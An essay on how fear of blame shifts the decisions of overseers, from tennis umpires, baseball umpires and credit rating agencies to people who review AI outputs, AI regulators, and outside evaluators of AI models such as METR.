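A police officer can avoid complaints by doing nothing, but a tennis umpire has to call every ball in or out. In March 2006, the men's professional tour began letting players challenge these calls. When a player did, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, showed where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the umpire's call if the two differed.

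The tour used Hawk-Eye for television broadcasts before players could challenge calls, so there are records of where balls landed in matches without review. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, used these records to compare 109 matches without review and 589 with it, all played between 2005 and 2008. The data didn't include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the umpire must have called it in.

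An "out" call stops the point and an "in" call lets it continue, so a wrong "in" call is like a wrongful permission and a wrong "out" call is like a wrongful refusal. The player hurt by either mistake is on the court and can object at once, unlike the people downstream of the factory. But reversing an "out" call has different consequences from reversing an "in" call. When Hawk-Eye shows that an "out" call was wrong, the players can't resume the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to someone, which often infuriates one player and much of the crowd.

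Once players could challenge calls, umpires called "in" on 49% of balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, up from 43%. Their error rate rose from 25% to about 33.5% for balls that landed just outside the line, and fell for balls that landed just inside it.

The matches with review mostly came later than those without, and the data don't identify individual umpires, so something besides review could have changed. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments observed both with and without review, the estimated shift between the two kinds of mistake shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. However, a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and the pool of umpires had stayed the same.

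Umpires didn't lean towards "in" to reduce the number of reversals. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, review corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls and only 22% of the wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who wanted as few reversals as possible would have leaned towards "out". Fear can explain the lean only if a reversed "out" call hurts the umpire at least 1.6 times as much as a reversed "in" call. That is plausible, given the argument over who gets the point after an "out" call is reversed.

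But even an umpire who didn't mind embarrassment would have a reason to lean towards "in", because review corrects wrong "in" calls more often than wrong "out" calls. Suppose she cares only about mistakes that nobody corrects and used to consider the two kinds equally bad. With these correction rates, she should now treat a wrong "out" call as 18% worse than a wrong "in" call, or about 35% worse if replaying a point makes up for only half the harm. An earlier version of the study estimated that umpires came to care 37% more about wrong "out" calls, and attributed this to how bad it feels to be overruled in public. The calculations aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the lean could have been sensible. These umpires would be like the conscientious judge Steinglass described, who rules in the direction that a higher court can correct.

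Umpires' calls after a reversal give some support to the idea that they disliked being reversed. After review overturned an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they called more of them out. The reaction to a reversed "out" call was larger by about nine percentage points per reversal. However, in a comparison of reversed calls with calls that review had upheld, the gap between the two reactions shrank to five points and could easily have been chance. An umpire might also change her calls because she learned something about her eyesight from the reversal, not because she disliked it.

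It isn't obvious that the lean made the umpiring worse:

| For every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | All mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Umpires made fewer initial mistakes under review, but after adjustment for differences between matches, the drop is 1.1 per 100 and not statistically significant. There is at least no sign that they became careless because a machine would catch their errors.

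If umpires had kept calling as they did before, and review had corrected the same proportion of each kind of mistake, 10.2 mistakes per 100 would have remained instead of 9.0. So the change in their calls helped if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but it would have done harm if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. Nothing in tennis suggests a ratio that high, but in the river permits example a wrongful permission was nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At that ratio, the same shift would have done harm even though the total number of mistakes fell.

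### Baseball, where a reversal is easy to carry out

In 2026, Major League Baseball adopted a similar system for judging pitches. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. A strike helps the pitcher and a ball helps the batter. Either side can now challenge the call immediately, and a camera system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

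By mid-June, batters had made 2,064 ball-strike challenges, and catchers and pitchers had made 2,388, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026) reports that the system reversed 54% of challenged calls over the whole season. A reversal doesn't create an awkward second decision, as it does in tennis, because the umpire just changes a strike to a ball or a ball to a strike.

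If umpires fear both sides about equally, the challenges should give them no new reason to favour either. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026, concentrating on pitches within three inches of the edge of a fixed reference zone. Between 2015 and 2025, umpires called strikes on 42% of pitches of the most common type of fastball that passed just outside the zone. In 2026 they did so on 25%. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of those that passed just inside, in both periods. For the other types of pitch, wrong strikes also fell by a third to a half, while wrong balls rose clearly for only one type.

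Umpires had favoured pitchers before, so the change moved them closer to neutral and need not mean they were giving in to batters. By mid-June, catchers and pitchers had won 1,395 challenges and batters 978, so the reversals don't suggest that umpires feared batters more. The most likely explanation is that most of the umpires' old mistakes were pitches wrongly called strikes, so they had more of those to correct.

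The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, and every umpire came under the challenge system at the same time. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition and for earlier trends, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the new definition from that of the challenges.

Baseball also shows that officials can avoid decisive calls even when players have no formal way to challenge them. Stanford Magazine's *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?* (2014) describes a study of more than a million pitches by Etan Green and David Daniels. A third strike puts the batter out, and when he already had two, umpires were up to 19 percentage points less likely to call a strike on pitches at the corners of the zone. They may have feared booing or an argument, or not wanted to decide the at-bat themselves. The challenge system doesn't seem to have ended this. In 2026, umpires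 still called the smallest zone when the batter had two strikes and no balls, and the largest when he had three balls and no strikes, where one more ball would have sent him to first base.

An arbitrator might also avoid dismissing a hopeless claim because she is reluctant to make a decisive call, and making her award impossible to challenge would not make her less reluctant. Not all officials share this reluctance. Before Hawk-Eye ball tracking, tennis umpires called most of the closest balls out, which ended the point.

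### Rating agencies that became harsher

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. After the 2008 financial crisis, many observers blamed it partly on inflated ratings of complex financial products. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which significantly increased the agencies' liability (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*). The Act also gave the financial regulator more power to penalise them for misstatements.

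This liability mostly threatens agencies that rate too generously. Investors who lose money on a highly rated bond have an obvious complaint, but they have little to sue over when a bond performs better than its poor rating. The threshold model therefore predicts that agencies will become stricter.

In the version of their study published in 2015, Dimitrov and colleagues found that credit rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act. The agencies also issued more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that turned out to be sound, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers found no evidence that the Act had made ratings more accurate or informative.

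An agency could produce this pattern without getting worse at judging companies. If it lowers its ratings whenever in doubt, it will downgrade more healthy companies along with the failing ones, and investors will learn less from each downgrade. The lower ratings might still be worthwhile if missed defaults are costly enough.

However, strictness can harm the companies being rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the Act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar companies with no rating. A further downgrade would have been expensive for them, and they seem to have become more cautious to avoid one. So the agencies' fear of liability may have made the companies they rate more timid as well.

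It is harder to say that the agencies feared lawsuits. The Act came just after a crisis that had humiliated them, and they might have become stricter even without the Act. Dimitrov and colleagues interpret the results as agencies protecting their reputations, which makes them more like Leaver's regulators than like a doctor worried about being sued.

### When being answerable improves judgement

Lee and colleagues cite a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which showed that knowing they will have to justify a decision can make people less biased or more biased, depending on the conditions. The studies of umpires and police suggest some of those conditions.

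Whether overseers become lenient or strict depends partly on whether they can do better by trying harder. When players could challenge their calls, tennis umpires' error rate on balls that landed between 20 and 100 millimetres from the line fell from 8% or 9%, by 1.7 percentage points on serves and 2 points on other shots. But on serves that landed within 20 millimetres, it rose from about 32% to 39%. A serve travels at about 150 kilometres an hour, so even an umpire who concentrates harder may not see which side of the line it hit, and she then has to make whichever call feels safer.

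Baseball umpires hardly got better at judging pitches either. Lee and colleagues separately measured where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and how consistently they applied it. In 2026 the edge moved more than earlier trends predicted, but consistency improved only about as much as it would have anyway. When the system reversed a call, the umpire tended to adjust the relevant edge for the rest of that game, but the researchers found no sign of the adjustment at the start of the next one. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small lasting effect, but the umpires seem to have become more cautious rather than learned to make better calls.

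Review reduced one form of favouritism. Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for star batters and a larger one for star pitchers. Those gaps narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. An umpire who gives a star the benefit of the doubt is deferring to him, so the threat of a challenge seems to have made umpires less deferential. This doesn't fit the broader claim if that claim depends on overseers being impartial when nobody can challenge them. If an overseer already favours the powerful, giving everyone else a way to challenge her can reduce that bias.

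Whether a supervisor becomes lenient or strict also depends on which part of the job gets reviewed. Hawk-Eye checks whether the umpire's call was right, whereas courts mostly check an arbitrator's procedure, and an arbitrator can add procedural steps without making a better decision. In Los Angeles, investigators heard a lot about how officers treated the people they stopped and very little about the crimes officers ignored.

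Prendergast uses a simple model to show how such one-sided review can first improve behaviour and then ruin it. In the model, an officer can arrest a suspect properly, use excessive force or drive past. But a proper arrest sometimes gets out of hand, or looks to an investigator as if it did. In the 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

Suppose a proper arrest is worth 1 to the officer after subtracting his effort, and excessive force adds another 1 because it makes the arrest more likely to succeed. Suspects have grounds to complain after 20% of proper arrests and 80% of forceful ones, and discipline costs him 10. His expected payoffs are then:

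| Share of those complaints that lead to discipline | Proper arrest | Excessive force | Driving past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | −1 | −6 | 0 |

In the model, the officer uses force if there is no discipline and makes proper arrests, as the public would want, if there is a moderate amount. If every complaint leads to discipline, he drives past, and a harsher penalty would only give him more reason to. The solution is to make driving past risky too. If it carried a 15% chance of the same penalty, it would be worth −1.5 to him, and he would make proper arrests again even if every complaint were upheld.

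Victims can't create that risk alone, so Prendergast suggests that departments could check a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up properly. He is less sure about body cameras, which discourage officers from using force by making suspects' complaints more credible, but record little about the crimes an officer chose not to investigate. An officer who already feels exposed may also respond to the cameras by making even fewer stops.

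## Does fear of blame make people defer to AI systems they review?

*Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article on stress in the profession, reports that some hospitals permanently store what an AI system found on each scan. If a radiologist dismisses a finding that turns out to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer can use this record to show that the software spotted it and she overruled the software. The record helps her if the software missed the tumour too.

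### Being wrong alone

The same imbalance could affect anyone who reviews an AI system's output. Suppose software recommends stopping a family's benefits, and the officer who must confirm the decision thinks the software is wrong. If she overrides it and the family turns out to be ineligible, the error is hers alone. If she confirms it and the family was eligible, she can say that she followed the system, as her colleagues do. The family experiences this as a refusal, but it is also a failure of oversight, because the officer let through an output she should have stopped.

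Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the software is wrong. Assume that both mistakes do the same amount of harm, 1, and that the blame costs her *o* after a wrong override and *a* after a wrong acceptance. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)(1 + *o*), and accepting has one of *p*(1 + *a*). She overrides only if

*p* > (1 + *o*) / (2 + *o* + *a*)

If *o* and *a* are equal, the threshold is 0.5, however large they are. If *o* is 2 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold rises to two-thirds, so she will confirm a recommendation she thinks has a 60% chance of being wrong.

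The imbalance could also run the other way. A newspaper might attack an official for rubber-stamping a computer's cruel mistake but ignore one who was too generous. With the two numbers swapped, the officer overrides whenever *p* is above one-third, which includes many recommendations she thinks are probably right. If either mistake could end her career, she may put off deciding by asking the family for more documents or passing the file to her manager, much as the doctor orders an unnecessary scan.

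Most of the experiments on which mistake people blame more have been about doctors.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Some legal scholars expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts have traditionally protected doctors who follow common practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. About a third failed comprehension checks and were excluded, which left 1,356 answers.

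Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. They also ran it with 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than those of potential jurors.

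A doctor in these stories who rejected the standard dose gave the unusual one, and vice versa. The average ratings are therefore easiest to read when sorted by what the patient received:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
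| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice raised participants' ratings of the doctor by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.68. Participants seemed to care more about whether she had followed the AI than about whether she had followed normal practice, which is the opposite of what the researchers expected. A doctor who received unusual advice also couldn't protect herself by giving the standard dose.

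In 2023, Americans showed the same pattern, but it was weaker. The AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The weaker effect counts against that prediction, though 2023 may be too early to judge. It's hard to say why the effect shrank, because the two experiments recruited people through different companies and the second excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing or not paying attention.

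The German doctors judged most leniently. They had almost no objection to an unusual dose if the AI had recommended it. They gave their lowest rating to a doctor who chose an unusual dose against the AI's advice, but even that rating was well above the midpoint of the scale. In 2023, no group's average fell below the midpoint for any version of the story, so a doctor who overrules an AI is judged less harshly than the comparisons might suggest.

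All of these participants also knew that the treatment had harmed the patient, as a jury would. A doctor choosing a dose doesn't yet know whether it will cause harm, and overriding bad advice makes harm less likely. Suppose an injured patient would win a lawsuit 30% of the time if the doctor had followed the AI and 45% of the time if she had rejected its advice. If the doctor thinks the AI's dose has a 20% chance of harming the patient and her own has a 10% chance, her risk of losing a lawsuit is 6% if she follows the AI and 4.5% if she rejects its advice. Even a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would overrule the AI in this case. The extra blame for overriding should change her decision only when the two options seem about equally dangerous, or when she isn't sure of her own judgement.

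### Radiologists who dismiss an alarm

In a randomised study that appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked potential jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The versions differed in what an AI system had said about the same scan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

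| What the AI did | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| There was no AI | 56.3% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| It missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist was clearly worse off if she had disagreed with the AI than if she had agreed with it. The gap was smaller in a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, but in the same direction. However, agreeing with the AI gave her no significant protection compared with having no AI at all. The evidence therefore better supports the first half of the blame mechanism, that wrongly overriding the system exposes a reviewer to blame, than the second, that making the same mistake as the system excuses her.

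Agreeing with an AI becomes a better excuse once jurors know the AI's record. Medicine@Brown (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that the error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly". Presumably, if an AI rarely misses a bleed, jurors conclude that a bleed it did miss was hard to see. This could make deference more attractive as systems improve, because agreeing with a system known to be accurate is a better defence than agreeing with a mediocre one. It could also make dismissing an accurate system's alarms riskier.

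These participants judged only missed diseases. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an alarm sends a healthy patient for more tests, but that patient has less reason to sue her than one whose disease she missed. To protect herself, she would accept the AI's alarms and overrule its all-clears too often, much like doctors who order unnecessary scans. So an increase in overrides wouldn't prove that reviewers had stopped being afraid, and a count that combined overridden alarms with overridden all-clears might show no change at all.

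Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Each of 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of a case in which an AI flagged a scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she looked once, compared with 53% when she looked twice.

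The second look did not help this patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. It may help other patients, since a radiologist who forms her own opinion first might be less easily swayed by the AI. Either way, she can reduce the blame for overriding an AI by adding a step to her procedure, without deferring to the AI. Radiologists who learn this may start to read every scan twice. Whether that is careful or merely defensive depends on how often the second look changes the diagnosis.

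### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame even if she had little real control over what happened, which protects the system and the company that built it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A benefits officer is in this position if she has two minutes for each file, can't see how the software reached its recommendation, and is the one who clicks "confirm".

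*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing this. Participants read about a person at a bank who worked in a team with either another person or an AI system. The team had made a mistake with loans, which in one story was discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the stories indicated which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the first person.

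Across four experiments, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people, participants gave that person between 7 and about 14 more points when the partner was an AI. It made little difference whether the mistake was serious or just a filing error. Participants who judged someone else's team gave the human about 64 or 65 points, nearly two-thirds of the responsibility, when her partner was an AI.

The effect also held when participants imagined themselves in the team. This is surprising because people usually prefer to blame someone else. In the first experiment, participants passed on less blame when they shared the work with an AI than with a colleague. They gave themselves 48 points with the AI, still slightly less than half, and 41 with the colleague.

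Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they see an AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to choose. In the second experiment, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments (publicly commit to their analysis in advance), but the effect appeared in all four.

If a reviewer can shift less blame onto an AI than onto a colleague, she gains less by agreeing with the AI. But none of the stories specified whether the human had questioned the AI or gone along with it, so we can't tell from the experiments whether deferring would have reduced her share of the blame. Blame gives her no reason to defer if she gets two-thirds of it either way, but it does if she gets even more after an override, as the mock-juror studies suggest.

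The EU's rules on human oversight could increase the blame overseers get for failures they had little chance to prevent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override or stop a system. This power is useful, but it also makes them look in control when something goes wrong. If people assign blame according to who seemed free to choose, an overseer who had a stop button but no time to use it may be blamed more than one who had no button. This is an inference, because the bank experiments didn't vary how much power the human had.

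In the European Commission's text, Article 14 also has a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A single reviewer who doubts a match can therefore block it without anyone else's agreement. But two people who wrongly confirm a match can share the blame, so the rule might also make each of them a little quicker to confirm one.

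The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that assesses claims for public benefits. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act began to apply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products and lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered companies' quality management.

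### Do reviewers act on the blame they expect?

Jurors' views matter only if reviewers anticipate them and change their decisions. Many reviewers do worry about liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's harmful outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

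Other doctors seem to vary widely in how much they worry about who would answer for an AI's misdiagnosis. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised this concern, with the share ranging from 12% to 85%. In one British survey, 28% of respondents were familiar with AI and 85% raised the concern, while in another, 77% were familiar and 19% raised it. Two surveys can't establish that familiarity reduces the worry, but the experience of some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service is consistent with that.

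*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation from June 2026, reports on radiologists who tried software that prioritizes chest X-rays for doctors to review. Before the trial, liability was their main legal and ethical concern, and it made a few of them feel "slightly vulnerable". Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had access to the patient's history and earlier scans, which the software did not.

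This is the most direct sign that anticipated blame discourages overrides, but it is a mild one. It comes from interviews with a small group, and the wariness didn't last. It might return, though, because patients who took part expected people to become less tolerant of errors as trust in the software grew, and the first lawsuit over an ignored AI warning could frighten radiologists who are now relaxed.

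*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists in an experiment gave AI predictions too little weight. If they generally deferred to AI, whether from fear or trust, they would have given the predictions too much weight. Seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, while seeing more information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent, although both may rest on the same image. That mistake will make a radiologist too confident when she and the AI agree, since the same shadow on the image may have led to both errors.

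The experiment is evidence against the idea that professionals will defer to a machine simply because it is available. It can't show that liability has no effect, because it varied the information radiologists had but not the consequences they faced for mistakes. Fear of blame might even improve the decisions of a radiologist who underrates the AI, by pushing her towards it.

### Deference without fear

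Some people defer to AI even when they have nothing to fear. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked what mark they would give.

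When the mark was three points too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.59 points away. Both groups left about half of the error in place. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the groups was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error that remained under the colleague label. The AI label made teachers correct less, but most of the error they left would have remained under the colleague label too.

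When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of both cases together found that the label's effect differed between them.

The teachers deferred somewhat more to the AI than to a colleague, but the experiment doesn't show whether fear of blame was the reason. The exercise was hypothetical, so no student was waiting for the mark, no parent could complain, and neither choice could hurt the teachers. The researchers also didn't vary whether teachers would have to answer for their decisions. Blame could still matter in real marking. Students complain about harsh marks much more than about generous ones, so a teacher has more need of an excuse for a harsh mark, and "the system gave you a 5" might sound more objective than "my colleague gave you a 5". Perhaps the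 teachers brought habits from work that began as self-protection, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

Trust doesn't neatly explain the result either. On scales from −5 to +5, the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of whether it was ethical was −1.33. Yet they accepted the AI's harsh mistakes, a contrast Dolan (2026) stresses in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This doesn't show that the teachers were afraid, because they could dislike AI grading in general and still think that a particular strict mark looks competent.

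Goulas and colleagues favour something like that explanation. In their analysis, teachers' opinion of the marker's ability accounted for most of the effect for harsh marks. But their findings on this point are inconsistent, because they report both that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the marker's ability and that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human. Teachers also answered the questions about ability after giving their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

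Blame is closer to a second factor, whether teachers saw the marker as responsible for its decision. Those who did were more likely to leave a harsh mark alone, and this accounted for about 47% of the effect. This share overlaps with the first, so the two add up to more than 100%. A reviewer who feels that someone else answers for a decision may check it less carefully. That is closer to complacency than to fear, and the remedy is the opposite, since making the reviewer more accountable might help.

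In other experiments, people deferred because they believed the AI. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to check answers by GPT-4, a model from 2023, to difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language. The freelancers could do as much online research as they liked, and afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. An officer who responded the same way would confirm a bad recommendation in the belief that it was right.

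The same researchers also found people deferring too little. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, an older model answered 75% of questions correctly on its own, but people who could consult it and had no other help answered only 69% correctly.

Doctors can keep believing an AI's wrong classifications even when they see the results of their decisions. DHInsights describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues. An AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond well to a treatment and those who wouldn't. The doctors then treated the patients and saw who recovered. They still believed the AI's categories, even in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect on any patient.

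Fear and belief may also reinforce each other. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people gradually lose the ability to detect errors when the burden of questioning a system seems to outweigh the benefit. He mainly has time pressure in mind, but blame is a burden too. An officer might confirm her first few doubtful recommendations because she is afraid to override them, find that nothing bad happens to her, and after a year stop noticing when recommendations are doubtful. By then, promising not to blame her for overrides might not change her decisions.

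To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to change only what reviewers risk. They could randomly assign reviewers to three groups and tell the first that their employer will investigate wrong overrides, the second that it will investigate wrong acceptances, and the third that it will investigate neither. None of the experiments with teachers, doctors and freelancers did this, and the mock-juror studies measured only how outsiders assign blame. Researchers should also ask each reviewer privately, before she decides, how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong. If the first group confirms outputs that its members rated as probably wrong, and the third group overrides such outputs, then fear is making the first group defer.

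## Do regulators, auditors and AI judges give way when challenged?

A benefits officer who reviews software recommendations decides one family's case at a time. Other overseers, such as a regulator that could order the software off the market or an evaluator who tests it before release, make decisions that affect a whole company or model. AI judges, models that assess the work of other models or people, now do some of the checking too. Any pressure on these overseers probably depends on who can challenge them and over which decision.

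### Suing a regulator that does nothing

In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using the drugs for executions, arguing that it had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the prisoners sued. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against them and held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

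If the FDA had ordered a manufacturer to stop selling the drugs, the manufacturer could have challenged the order in court. The Supreme Court defended treating a refusal to act differently. It reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where to spend its limited resources. It also reasoned that an agency that does nothing usually isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property, whereas an agency that acts gives a court something definite to review.

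Congress can override the presumption by passing a law that tells an agency when it must enforce, and the Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency abandoned its duties altogether. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court held unanimously that judges can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires. Environmentalists had complained that the government was failing to preserve potential wilderness in Utah, and the Court found that duty too general for judges to compel. By the same logic, the public could probably sue an AI regulator that missed a legal deadline for publishing a safety standard, but not one that was doing too little to keep AI safe.

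This puts an American regulator in much the same position as the official who grants river permits. But regulators can also be challenged outside the courts. One that ignores a dangerous product may have to explain itself to Congress and the press, so we can't conclude from the law alone that regulators are too lenient.

The imbalance is smaller in the EU. The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a violation complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account. The Act doesn't expressly let them sue if the authority does nothing, so whether they can depends on other law. Under EU data protection law, a person can go to court if the authority fails to handle a complaint or report on its progress within three months. But while a company can always challenge a fine, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a violation doesn't always have to impose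 a fine or other corrective measure.

Clear cases of AI regulators holding back for fear of a lawsuit are hard to find. One possible example is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions in May 2025. Business groups, state legislators and the governor had all objected. Some said the agency was exceeding its authority, which is also what a company would argue in court. The board may have feared a lawsuit, but it may also have given in to political pressure or found the objections convincing.

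The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems is even weaker evidence, because lawmakers made that decision, not a regulator that would have to defend an order in court.

Researchers could separate the causes by looking at what a regulator removes from its drafts. If it fears litigation, it should cut the parts a court is most likely to strike down, even if they would cost companies little. If it is responding to lobbying, it should cut the parts that cost companies most, including those on solid legal ground. The regulator's internal legal advice would also help, but agencies rarely publish it.

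### Evaluators who need an invitation

A company can stop giving an outside evaluator access, so it rarely needs to sue. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations but relies on AI companies for access and usage credits. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR listed companies' willingness to provide access among the factors that would determine how much auditing it did.

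Companies have also had a say in what METR publishes about them. In September 2026, METR (2026) released a summary of its tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved the final version. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of its staff.

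In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about what happened after they wrote the draft, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator who knows about a veto writes a milder draft.

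Anthropic has since given up some of that control. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language news site InternetUA, reports that the team has six researchers and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

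Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The donations METR receives help it stay financially independent, but operational independence is harder when the researchers work on laptops that Anthropic issued.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

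SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. These ties raise a worry about capture, which guaranteed access wouldn't resolve.

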